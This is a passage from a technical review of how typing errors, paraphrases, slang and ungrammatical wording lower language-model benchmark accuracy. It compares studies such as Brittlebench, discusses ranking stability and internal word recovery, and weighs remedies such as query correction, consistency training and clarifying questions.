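|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
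| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 0.4 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | −2.1 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | −2.6 | 21.6 |

Typing errors hurt every model more than paraphrases did. However, the default setting for typing errors damages about half the words, far more than most people mistype. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in fluent English, which may be easier for a model to process than the original.

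Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop in the table, losing half its clean score when the prompt was enclosed in quotation marks. This drop has little to do with how people write, but it appears to be the source of the paper's headline figure of about 21%.

GPT-5's results are odd. Its score fell 3.7 points when the researchers just added spaces around punctuation, a change that lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points, yet padding barely affected it. Its clean score was also below that of the much smaller Qwen3 4B, probably because the researchers limited GPT-5 to minimal reasoning. They ran each condition only once, so an unnoticed difference between batches of runs could explain the uneven drops. If that difference accounts for about 4 points of every drop outside the padding group, GPT-5 lost about 5 points to the typing errors themselves and 1 to paraphrases, much like the other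 models.

### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

Romanou and colleagues also separate the difficulty of the questions from sensitivity to wording. They record 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, for every question in every wording, and split the variance:

total variance = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

The first part reflects how hard the questions are for that model. The second reflects sensitivity to wording, and its share of the total is the model's brittleness score.

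Suppose a model answers three questions, each worded four ways. It always gets the first right and the second wrong, and it gets the third right in two wordings. The questions' average scores are 1, 0 and 0.5, and the variance of those averages is 0.167. The variance within a question is 0 for the first two and 0.25 for the third, an average of 0.083. The total variance is 0.25, so the brittleness score is 0.083/0.25, or one third.

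In Brittlebench, changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares overstate the effect of noisy writing because they also include the effects of padding and personas, and any random variation between runs.

Guessing can also raise the score, since a model that doesn't know an answer may switch guesses when the wording changes. This could explain why more than half the variance on the PhD-level GPQA questions came from the prompt. Romanou and colleagues suggest instead that models have reached similar levels of competence on MMLU and GPQA, which leaves wording as the main source of variance. That is plausible for MMLU but less so for a benchmark as hard as GPQA.

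### Whether larger models lose less

In Brittlebench, larger models lost slightly less to typing errors than smaller models in the same family. The drop was 9.3 points for Qwen3 4B and 7.5 for Qwen3 32B, and 9.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.1 for Llama 3.1 70B. An eight- or ninefold increase in size therefore reduced the drop by only about 2 points.

Across model families, size is a poor guide to how steeply accuracy declines. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU questions with typing errors in 10%, 30% and 50% of the words. At 50%, Gemma 7B lost 3.4 points, Phi-4, the largest and most accurate model, lost 6.8, and Phi-3.5-mini lost 10.6.

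Phi-4's score falls fastest at the lowest error rates, which are the most realistic. It lost 2.4 points when 10% of the words had errors, then 2.1 and 2.4 points over the next two steps, each of which added errors to twice as many words.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, lost fewer points than Phi-4 (5.5) but a larger share of its advantage over guessing. Guessing would score 25%. Llama's clean score was 46.0%, so the drop removed 26% of its advantage, while Phi-4, with a clean score of 76.9%, lost 13% of its own.

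A stronger claim about size has the same problem. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters on MMLU, SQuAD (questions with answers in a supplied passage) and AMEGA (open questions about clinical cases). One set of variants replaced words with synonyms, and another changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive.

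With synonym substitutions, larger models lost less on SQuAD and AMEGA but more on MMLU, where the correlation between size and absolute drop was 0.84. The researchers conclude that scale can make a model more fragile. However, the smallest models' MMLU scores had almost no room to fall. Gemma 3 270M scored 13% on the clean questions, below the score expected from guessing. The last column below corrects for guessing.

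| Model | Clean MMLU score | Drop with synonyms | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 points | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 points | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 points | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 points | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 16% |

On this scale, the larger model in each pair loses a smaller share, so the evidence that size does harm largely disappears.

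Lost content probably also contributed to the MMLU drops. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the rewriting changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". This removed a cue that could help only models that had learned the name.

Larger models have a clearer advantage in how consistently they answer a question when it is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. The table shows the results for six sizes of Qwen3 on the GSM8K maths problems. The last column is the share of problems that a model got right in some wordings and wrong in others.

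| Qwen3 size | Clean score | Average drop | Right in some wordings, wrong in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.7% | 4.4 points | 47.6% |
| 1.7B | 83.1% | 5.7 points | 31.7% |
| 4B | 90.8% | 5.2 points | 23.1% |
| 8B | 93.2% | 6.3 points | 20.8% |
| 14B | 94.6% | 5.6 points | 17.2% |
| 32B | 94.2% | 5.4 points | 16.5% |

The share of unstable problems fell by almost two thirds as the models grew, but the average drop barely changed. Paraphrases that changed the problem may account for part of this shared drop, as with the ESL-style variants. Human reviewers agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample of paraphrases had exactly the same meaning as the original, so up to 8% may not have. When Faghih and colleagues scored each problem by its most common verdict instead of scoring every answer, Qwen3 32B's drop shrank from 5.4 points to 1.9, so most of its loss came from a minority of the wordings.

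A model can answer consistently and still be inaccurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones gave more consistent answers to paraphrases (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models the more accurate ones were less consistent (−0.51). Six of the weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24%, as if they always chose the same option, which would make their answers consistent however a question was worded.

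*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), an older comparison, also found that a more accurate model can be less robust. Flan-T5-XXL was the most robust model, while Llama 3 70B was more accurate but only moderately robust. Newer models have since replaced both.

### Whether clean rankings hold

Two of these studies reached opposite conclusions about rankings, although both used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

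τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs have switched places.

Lunardi and colleagues generated five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the paraphrases, five scored about the same and one scored higher. The declines were similar enough across models that the rank correlation τ stayed above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. The researchers conclude that rankings are relatively stable even though scores on the original wording are too high.

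Kostić and colleagues conclude that rankings are unstable, based on the following results.

| | MMLU | SQuAD | AMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15,858 | 1,000 | 135 |
| Average drop, synonyms | 7.7 points | 3.4 points | 1.25 out of 50 |
| Average drop, rearranged sentences | 1.6 points | 2.7 points | 0.54 out of 50 |
| τ, synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| τ, rearranged sentences | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

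Most of these values are close to the "above 0.9" that Lunardi and colleagues call stable, so the disagreement is partly about labels. Kostić and colleagues called two rankings strictly equivalent only if they had strong evidence that τ exceeds 0.9. With synonyms on SQuAD, the estimate was 0.93 but the confidence interval went down to 0.83, so they rated the rankings only moderately equivalent (τ above 0.8).

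Scores dropped the most on MMLU, but model rankings were also the most stable there. A large drop doesn't change the rankings if every model's score falls by a similar amount.

How often models switch order also depends on which models are compared. Lunardi and colleagues included models with average clean scores from 24% to 87%, and a model at 24% is very unlikely to overtake one at 80%. Six of the models seem to have always picked the same option. Of the 561 pairs, 168 match one of these six with a better model, and almost none of those pairs could switch.

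On SQuAD, many of the models were nearly tied. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th place with synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th with rearranged sentences. On one of the three SQuAD measures, these two models and six others had clean scores within one point of one another. Small random differences are enough to reorder models this close, and a new sample of 1,000 clean questions might also have reordered them. AMEGA has only 135 questions, so chance affects its results even more.

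Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompt altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The rankings are less disordered than this figure suggests, because six models form 15 pairs and a switch in any one pair counts as a changed order. If each pair had a 1-in-15 chance of switching, independently of the others, about 64% of rankings would change.

Spearman's rank correlation, which gives more weight to models that move several places, shows better how much the order changed. It averaged 0.82 with typing errors and 0.84 to 0.89 with paraphrases. For comparison, swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in a ranking of six models would give about 0.83. The correlation was lowest, at 0.63, when line breaks surrounded the prompt. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the figure for typing errors rose to 0.95.

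These correlations come from individual benchmarks. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the open-weight models ranked in the same order with typing errors as without them. Across all eight models, the only change in ranking was that Claude Opus 4.5 overtook Qwen3 32B, by 0.4 points.

One exception may be due to the answer format. On clean GSM8K questions in Brittlebench, Qwen3 32B scored 11 points higher than Llama 3.3 70B, but with word-level noise the two scored almost the same, at 50.2% and 50.5%. Qwen's clean score was only 65%, whereas Faghih and colleagues measured 94% for the same model on a sample of the same problems. The Brittlebench program may have failed to extract many of Qwen's answers, so the disappearance of the gap is weak evidence that Qwen handles noisy problems badly.

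Changing the answer options can alter model rankings more than changing the question. In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), shuffling the options changed the rank of 5 of 11 models and lowered τ to 0.56. This matters for benchmarks but probably less for user queries, which rarely include a list of options.

A model that leads by ten points on clean questions will usually still lead on noisy ones, but a lead of one or two points may disappear. Choosing between close candidates therefore requires comparing them directly on noisy queries.

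### Medical training and instruction tuning

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical models' larger clinical vocabulary helps them recognise the same case in different words. They compared 16 general and medical models from similar families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They reworded each of 200 multiple-choice questions in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with lay ones and doing the reverse.

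The checks on meaning were unusually strict. At least two of three models trained to detect contradictions had to classify each version as implying the other. Two LLM judges and a clinician then reviewed the variants, which left 1,761 of the original 2,000.

The researchers measured how often rewording a question changed the model's answer, and whether any rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Several medical models were among the most stable, but strong general models were competitive with them.

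Medical training had equally uneven effects on clean accuracy. On MedQA, the biomedical version of Qwen3 8B scored 72% and the general version 56%, but BioMistral scored slightly lower than Mistral (36% and 38%). With 100 questions per dataset, only the Qwen3 gap is good evidence of a difference. The general and medical versions of Qwen2.5 3B had identical accuracy and confidence on both datasets, so the medical version may hardly differ from the original, or the same results may appear twice.

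These findings are consistent with the mixed results in earlier sections, where MedGemma gave steadier advice than general models but UltraMedical was no better at defining medical terms. Models labelled "medical" therefore still need to be tested with reworded cases.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also has no consistent effect on tolerance for typing errors. Kodavali and Singh tested four models with and without it. The table shows how much each MMLU score drops when half the words contain errors, with the clean score in brackets.

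| Model | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 points (49.6%) | 4.6 points (56.9%) |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 points (61.8%) | 6.6 points (50.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 points (63.4%) | 7.1 points (68.0%) |
| Mistral 7B | 6.4 points (59.1%) | 5.7 points (59.6%) |

Two models lost less after tuning and two lost more. The standard deviation across random draws of the noise was about 0.5 to 1 point, so only the difference for Gemma 7B is clearly larger than random variation.

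Kodavali and Singh conclude that instruction tuning makes models more robust, but they base this on IFEval, where they changed the task itself, for example by replacing a ban on commas with a ban on semicolons. Models trained to follow instructions unsurprisingly do better with new instructions, but this has little bearing on how well they handle misspelled ones.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning gives a model a chance to work out what a garbled question means before it answers. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, using typing errors, missing function words and extra spaces.

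| | Clean score | Score with noise | Drop | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points | 35% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points | 34% |

Reasoning reduced the drop by 0.41 points, which is statistically significant but small. It had almost no effect on the drop as a proportion of the errors the model already made. It mainly raised accuracy on both clean and noisy questions.

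Faghih and colleagues ran all six sizes of Qwen3 with and without long reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy and consistency, although many answers still changed with the wording. But when Lunardi and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, consistency fell by about 7% and accuracy usually rose by less than 3%.

The difference may come from training. Qwen3 was trained to reason at length, while many of the models that Lunardi and colleagues tested were not, and some produced false steps when asked to reason. Reasoning also can't restore a missing number or a deleted "not", so it helps only when the noisy question still contains the information needed to answer it.

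### Tests of the newest models

The newest models in this section's comparisons are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both tested in Brittlebench. The tests of learner grammar and typing errors described earlier went up to GPT-5.2, and the database tests included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. *AgentPerturb* covered GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but its averages don't isolate changes to the user's request.

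None of these tests covers GPT-6, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the curves may not describe the models people use now. The trend within model families suggests that newer models lose less, but GPT-5's results in Brittlebench are a reason to test this rather than assume it.

### What a fair comparison needs

Every model should answer the same variants, and the researcher should check that those variants preserve the meaning of the original question. Repeating the clean queries alongside the noisy ones would also reveal any difference between batches of runs, which may have distorted GPT-5's results.

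Clean scores should appear next to the drops. In *LANTERN*, Gemma 2 2B's score on MMLU-Pro tripled from 7% on clean questions to 22% with errors in a tenth of the words, which makes it look like one of the most robust models. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so 7% is below the score expected from guessing, and something probably went wrong in the clean run. As the share of words with errors rose from 10% to 50%, the model's score declined slightly, as other models' scores did.

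Researchers should also state how they measure the decline and preferably report more than one measure. On MMLU with synonyms, Gemma 3 27B lost more than three times as many points as Gemma 3 1B but a slightly smaller share of its advantage over guessing.

A claim that one model declines more than another needs a confidence interval for the difference between their declines. In Brittlebench, the worst word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points (95% interval 4.2 to 10.1) and Qwen3 32B's by 7.5 points (3.2 to 15.6). Those intervals are wide partly because some benchmarks are more sensitive to noise than others, which affects both models. Comparing the two models' declines question by question would give a more precise estimate of the difference.

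## Why answers get worse and what reduces the loss

Noisy wording can lower accuracy in at least four ways. The evidence is strongest for misspelled words and undefined terms, because researchers have altered the suspected cause and seen accuracy change. Explanations based on odd grammar and casual tone are plausible, but the experiments so far don't link them to wrong answers.

### A misspelled word comes apart

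Some models represent "young" as one token but split the misspelling "youneg" into two, "you" and "neg". The model then has to work out the intended word over a series of layers, each of which updates the list of numbers that represents each token.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama 2 7B, now an old model, combines the pieces of a word. In the first two layers, the last piece draws information from the earlier ones. Later layers then add a stored representation of the whole word. To check whether the model had put the word together, the researchers compared its representation of the last piece with those of every word in its vocabulary.

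Cutting correctly spelled words into two or more pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", still left the original word as the closest match at the best layer more than 80% of the time. Inserting, deleting or swapping letters reduced this to about 40%. Splitting a word is therefore only part of the problem, and wrong letters make the word harder to recover.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether the model needs the rebuilt word to answer, which these observations don't show. They split correctly spelled questions into single letters, then removed the part of each letter's representation that pointed to the whole word. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all when it began in the late ones. Preventing the letters of a word from exchanging information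 also did more harm when it began in early layers. Both interventions continued to the last layer, so starting earlier also affected more layers, which could explain some of the difference.

Splitting words lowered accuracy less for larger models in the same family. On a set of easy science questions, it fell by 24.5 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 6.7 for the 3B version and 2.3 for the 7B version. Better word recovery may therefore be one reason larger models lose less accuracy to typing errors, although this test had no misspellings.

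There is less evidence that parts of a model specialise in correcting typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* looked for neurons, the individual units in a layer, that were more active on misspelled text than on clean text or on correct words split into the same number of pieces. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers then switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly to errors.

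| Model | Clean definitions, before and after | Misspelled definitions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% → 84% | 86% → 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% → 93% | 93% → 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 96% | 95% → 91% |

Switching off random neurons did little harm, so the selected ones are important. But switching those off lowered accuracy at least as much on clean definitions as on misspelled ones, which suggests that they help with reading in general. The evidence for attention heads, which pass information between tokens, is weaker still. In the two larger models, switching off the heads that responded most to errors did less harm than switching off random heads.

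### A term has no learned meaning

A model may not know what a term means even when the term is spelled correctly. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) studied this problem in documents such as contracts, which define a term in one clause and use it in others. If a search system retrieves only a later clause, the model has to guess the definition. On synthetic multiple-choice questions, adding the definition raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 70% to 97%.

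This intervention changed the text, not the model's internals, but it is good evidence that the missing definition caused most of the errors. The result also fits the "FZ" example from *X-SYNTH* and the results with invented drug slang.

### Odd grammar and casual tone

Grammatical errors can hide who did what to whom. In the invented query "my son take tablet my mother, is ok?", the son may have swallowed his grandmother's tablet or taken a tablet to her. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* that models may represent this information only weakly. In four models, sentences with similar grammar had similar representations whether or not the same person was doing the action, whereas people's judgments of similarity depended on who was doing what.

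Some attention heads did track these roles regardless of sentence structure, so models can extract them. The experiments compared representations and did not test whether bad grammar leads to wrong answers. The small effect of dialect rewriting on maths scores suggests that non-standard grammar often leaves the roles clear enough.

Casual wording might instead change how a model answers a question it has understood. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that in real ChatGPT conversations, the model adapted its wording to the user's more than users adapted theirs to the model's. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for the internal source of such shifts in Gemma 2 9B. They used words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire", so that the word alone would not indicate the tone.

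The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They scored each of 131,072 features as follows:

score = share of slang uses that activate the feature − share of literal uses that activate it

The researchers listed the 100 highest-scoring features for each of three languages: English, Hebrew and Russian. Nine features appeared on all three lists at one layer, and ten did at a deeper layer. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists shared fewer than one feature on average and never more than seven.

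They then strengthened or weakened the ten shared features while the model completed sentences in nine languages. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of the completions from 0 to 1. In the six languages that the researchers had not used to find the features, average formality fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. Steering with random features did not have the same effect. The ratings agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.62), but formality shifted in the same direction in every language.

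This intervention shows that the features influence how formal a model's output is. The researchers didn't measure accuracy or effort, so the result doesn't show that the features reduce either. A direct test would steer a model towards formality while it answers casual questions and check whether its accuracy recovers.

### Rewriting the query before answering

If noise makes a question harder to read, one remedy is to clean up the question before answering it. *GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added noise to primary-school maths problems and compared three ways of getting models to refine each problem before solving it. Refining meant removing irrelevant details and restructuring the important ones.

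| Method | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Asking for it in the prompt | 2% to 12% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 4% to 13% |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results | 3% to 25% |

The prompt takes the fewest resources because it needs no training, although the model still has to write more text for every query. Reinforcement learning had the largest maximum gain, but the ranges overlap, so it may not always be worth the training. Commercial models were more robust to the noise than open-source ones, so they probably have less to gain. Some of the improvement may come from removing distractions, which would not help with a short query that is merely misspelled.

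Rewriting customers' messages did not help in a test by Zhang and Yu. They trained Mistral 7B to identify what customers wanted, using 13,000 messages to human agents, and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the terse or ungrammatical test messages to resemble the training data, accuracy fell by 1.9%, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. Claude changed politeness and vocabulary as well as grammar, so it had more opportunities to lose a useful detail than if it had only corrected spelling.

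Much of the damage can also remain after correction. Informal writing in Hausa, a language spoken mostly in West Africa, often has missing or extra spaces and plain Latin letters in place of special Hausa ones. In *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts*, Wali and Nisioi (2025) added such errors to more than 400,000 clean sentences and trained models to reverse them. They then gave GPT-5.4 the original, noisy and corrected versions of several tests. The last column is calculated from their scores.

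| Task | Original | Noisy | Cleaned | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people, places and organisations (F1) | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 40% |
| Multiple-choice questions on five subjects | 79% | 74% | 76% | 40% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 73% | 64% | 66% | 22% |
| Maths problems | 58% | 49% | 49% | 0% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect. Scores for finding names fell most because the task depends on exact word boundaries, which the cleaning did not fully restore. The two-point gains on the multiple-choice and sentence tests are small enough to be due to chance.

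In the researchers' correction test, the noisy text had a word error rate of about 50%. A specialised model with 418 million parameters reduced this to 8%, while GPT-5.1 reduced it to 27%. A large general model is therefore not always the best corrector, at least in a language with relatively little training text. Results for English might be better.

A native speaker checked 500 corrections and judged 71.6% correct, 27% incorrect and 1.4% worse than the noisy text. Many of the incorrect ones kept the main meaning. Errors that produced another sensible sentence were the hardest to catch. In Hausa, for example, removing one space can change "the food is not delicious" to "food bought on credit is delicious".

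### Training on noisy and clean pairs

Another remedy is to train the model to give the same answer to both versions of a query. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, call their method CoIPO. Each training example contains a clean prompt, a noisy version of it, an unrelated prompt and the correct answer to the clean one. Training works as follows:

1. Add the correct answer to each of the three prompts.
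2. Record the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens at each position in the answer.
3. Adjust the model so that the noisy prompt's probabilities move closer to the clean prompt's and further from the unrelated prompt's.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = KL(noisy, clean) − KL(noisy, unrelated)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if they are identical. The unrelated prompt discourages the model from making its probabilities the same for every prompt.

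The researchers tested the method on five classification datasets with four kinds of noise in the instruction, including misspellings, substituted words and irrelevant additions. For comparison, they also used standard fine-tuning on noisy prompts, without pairing them with clean ones. The scores for noisy instructions below are averages over the four kinds.

| Model | Clean score before training | Noisy score before training | Noisy score, ordinary fine-tuning | Noisy score, CoIPO |
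|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.3% | 71.5% | 76.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.0% | 76.8% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.2% | 79.5% | 84.0% | 84.9% |

CoIPO had the highest score on noisy prompts at every model size, but its lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 6.8 points to 0.9 as the models grew. For a large model, including noisy prompts in the training data may therefore work nearly as well as CoIPO.

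The 7B model's clean score also rose, from 75.3% to 83.9%, so much of the improvement came from getting better at the tasks in general. The training data covered tasks similar to those in the tests, including sentiment analysis and recognising paraphrases. On unfamiliar tasks, the 7B model's score rose from 70.1% to 74.4% for GSM8K but fell from 35.6% to 32.8% for programming problems. The two larger models improved on both.

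Varied training data also helped in Zhang and Yu's customer-service test. Training on the original messages together with terse and polished rewrites raised accuracy by 2.9%. Training on only the terse rewrites lowered it by 2.6%, even though these most resembled messages to chatbots. But the combined set was about three times as large as the others, so the gain may not be due to variety alone.

Training adds no delay when a user sends a query, but it requires access to the model's weights and suitable pairs of clean and noisy queries. The pairs also need checking, because if the noisy version changes the question's meaning, the model learns to ignore a difference that matters.

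### Asking the user what they meant

If a query lacks essential information, the user can often supply it, but models don't ask often enough. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous query when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when given only the query. Adding retrieved documents made them less likely to ask, whether or not the query was ambiguous. A system with document search may therefore need an explicit instruction to check for ambiguity before it answers.

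The wording of a clarifying question matters too. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked for an amount from a financial table that covered two years. One model asked for "more context", the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong answer. A model trained with the paper's method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure. CIGAsk rewards a question if the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely, which discourages vague questions.

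This is a single example, and it involves a missing detail rather than slang or bad grammar. Still, it suggests that when a term is unfamiliar, a specific question such as "What does FZ stand for?" is more useful than "Can you explain?" Asking adds a message and uses up some of the user's patience, so it makes little sense when a misspelling has only one likely reading.

### When clean-up removes the right word

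Automatic clean-up can replace an unusual but correct term with a more common one. Rare words are the most likely to look like mistakes, and answers often depend on them. Denitto and Savoldi found that models sometimes treat unfamiliar slang as a misspelling, and the Hausa correction model changed the place name "Pridnestrovie" to "Pridnistria".

Suppose someone asks, "can i take ibuprofen with ITP". ITP is a disorder that makes bleeding more likely, and ibuprofen can add to that risk. If a clean-up step changes "ITP" to "UTI", a urinary tract infection, the model will answer a different and usually less dangerous question. The rewritten query looks normal, so the mistake is likely to go unnoticed.

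A safer query-cleaning system would leave names, numbers and abbreviations unchanged, give the answering model both the original and cleaned queries, and show the user any change to an important word. These precautions would also help when a system rephrases its own searches.

### Matching the remedy to the noise

Correcting a word makes sense only if the intended word is clear. For an undefined term, a definition is better. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) recommends defining important terms in the prompt, even when they are standard in the field. It also found that models sometimes correctly identify what an unclear term covers but then fail to apply this, so a glossary won't prevent every error.

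The table lists the most suitable remedy for each kind of noise. The recommendations for typing errors and undefined terms have the most direct support, while those for grammar and casual wording are more tentative.

| Noise | Remedy to try first | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Train on noisy text, or correct only obvious misspellings | Training needs access to the model, and correction can damage names |
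| Grammatical errors | Leave the query alone if its meaning is clear, and otherwise ask | An extra message |
| Casual wording | Usually nothing, but have the model restate long or rambling problems first | More text to generate, and a restatement may drop a detail |
| Unfamiliar slang | Use the surrounding text, then ask about the specific word | An extra message |
| In-house terms | Supply a definition from a glossary or past work | Someone has to keep the definitions up to date |
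| Missing information | Ask for the specific detail | The user may not know it |
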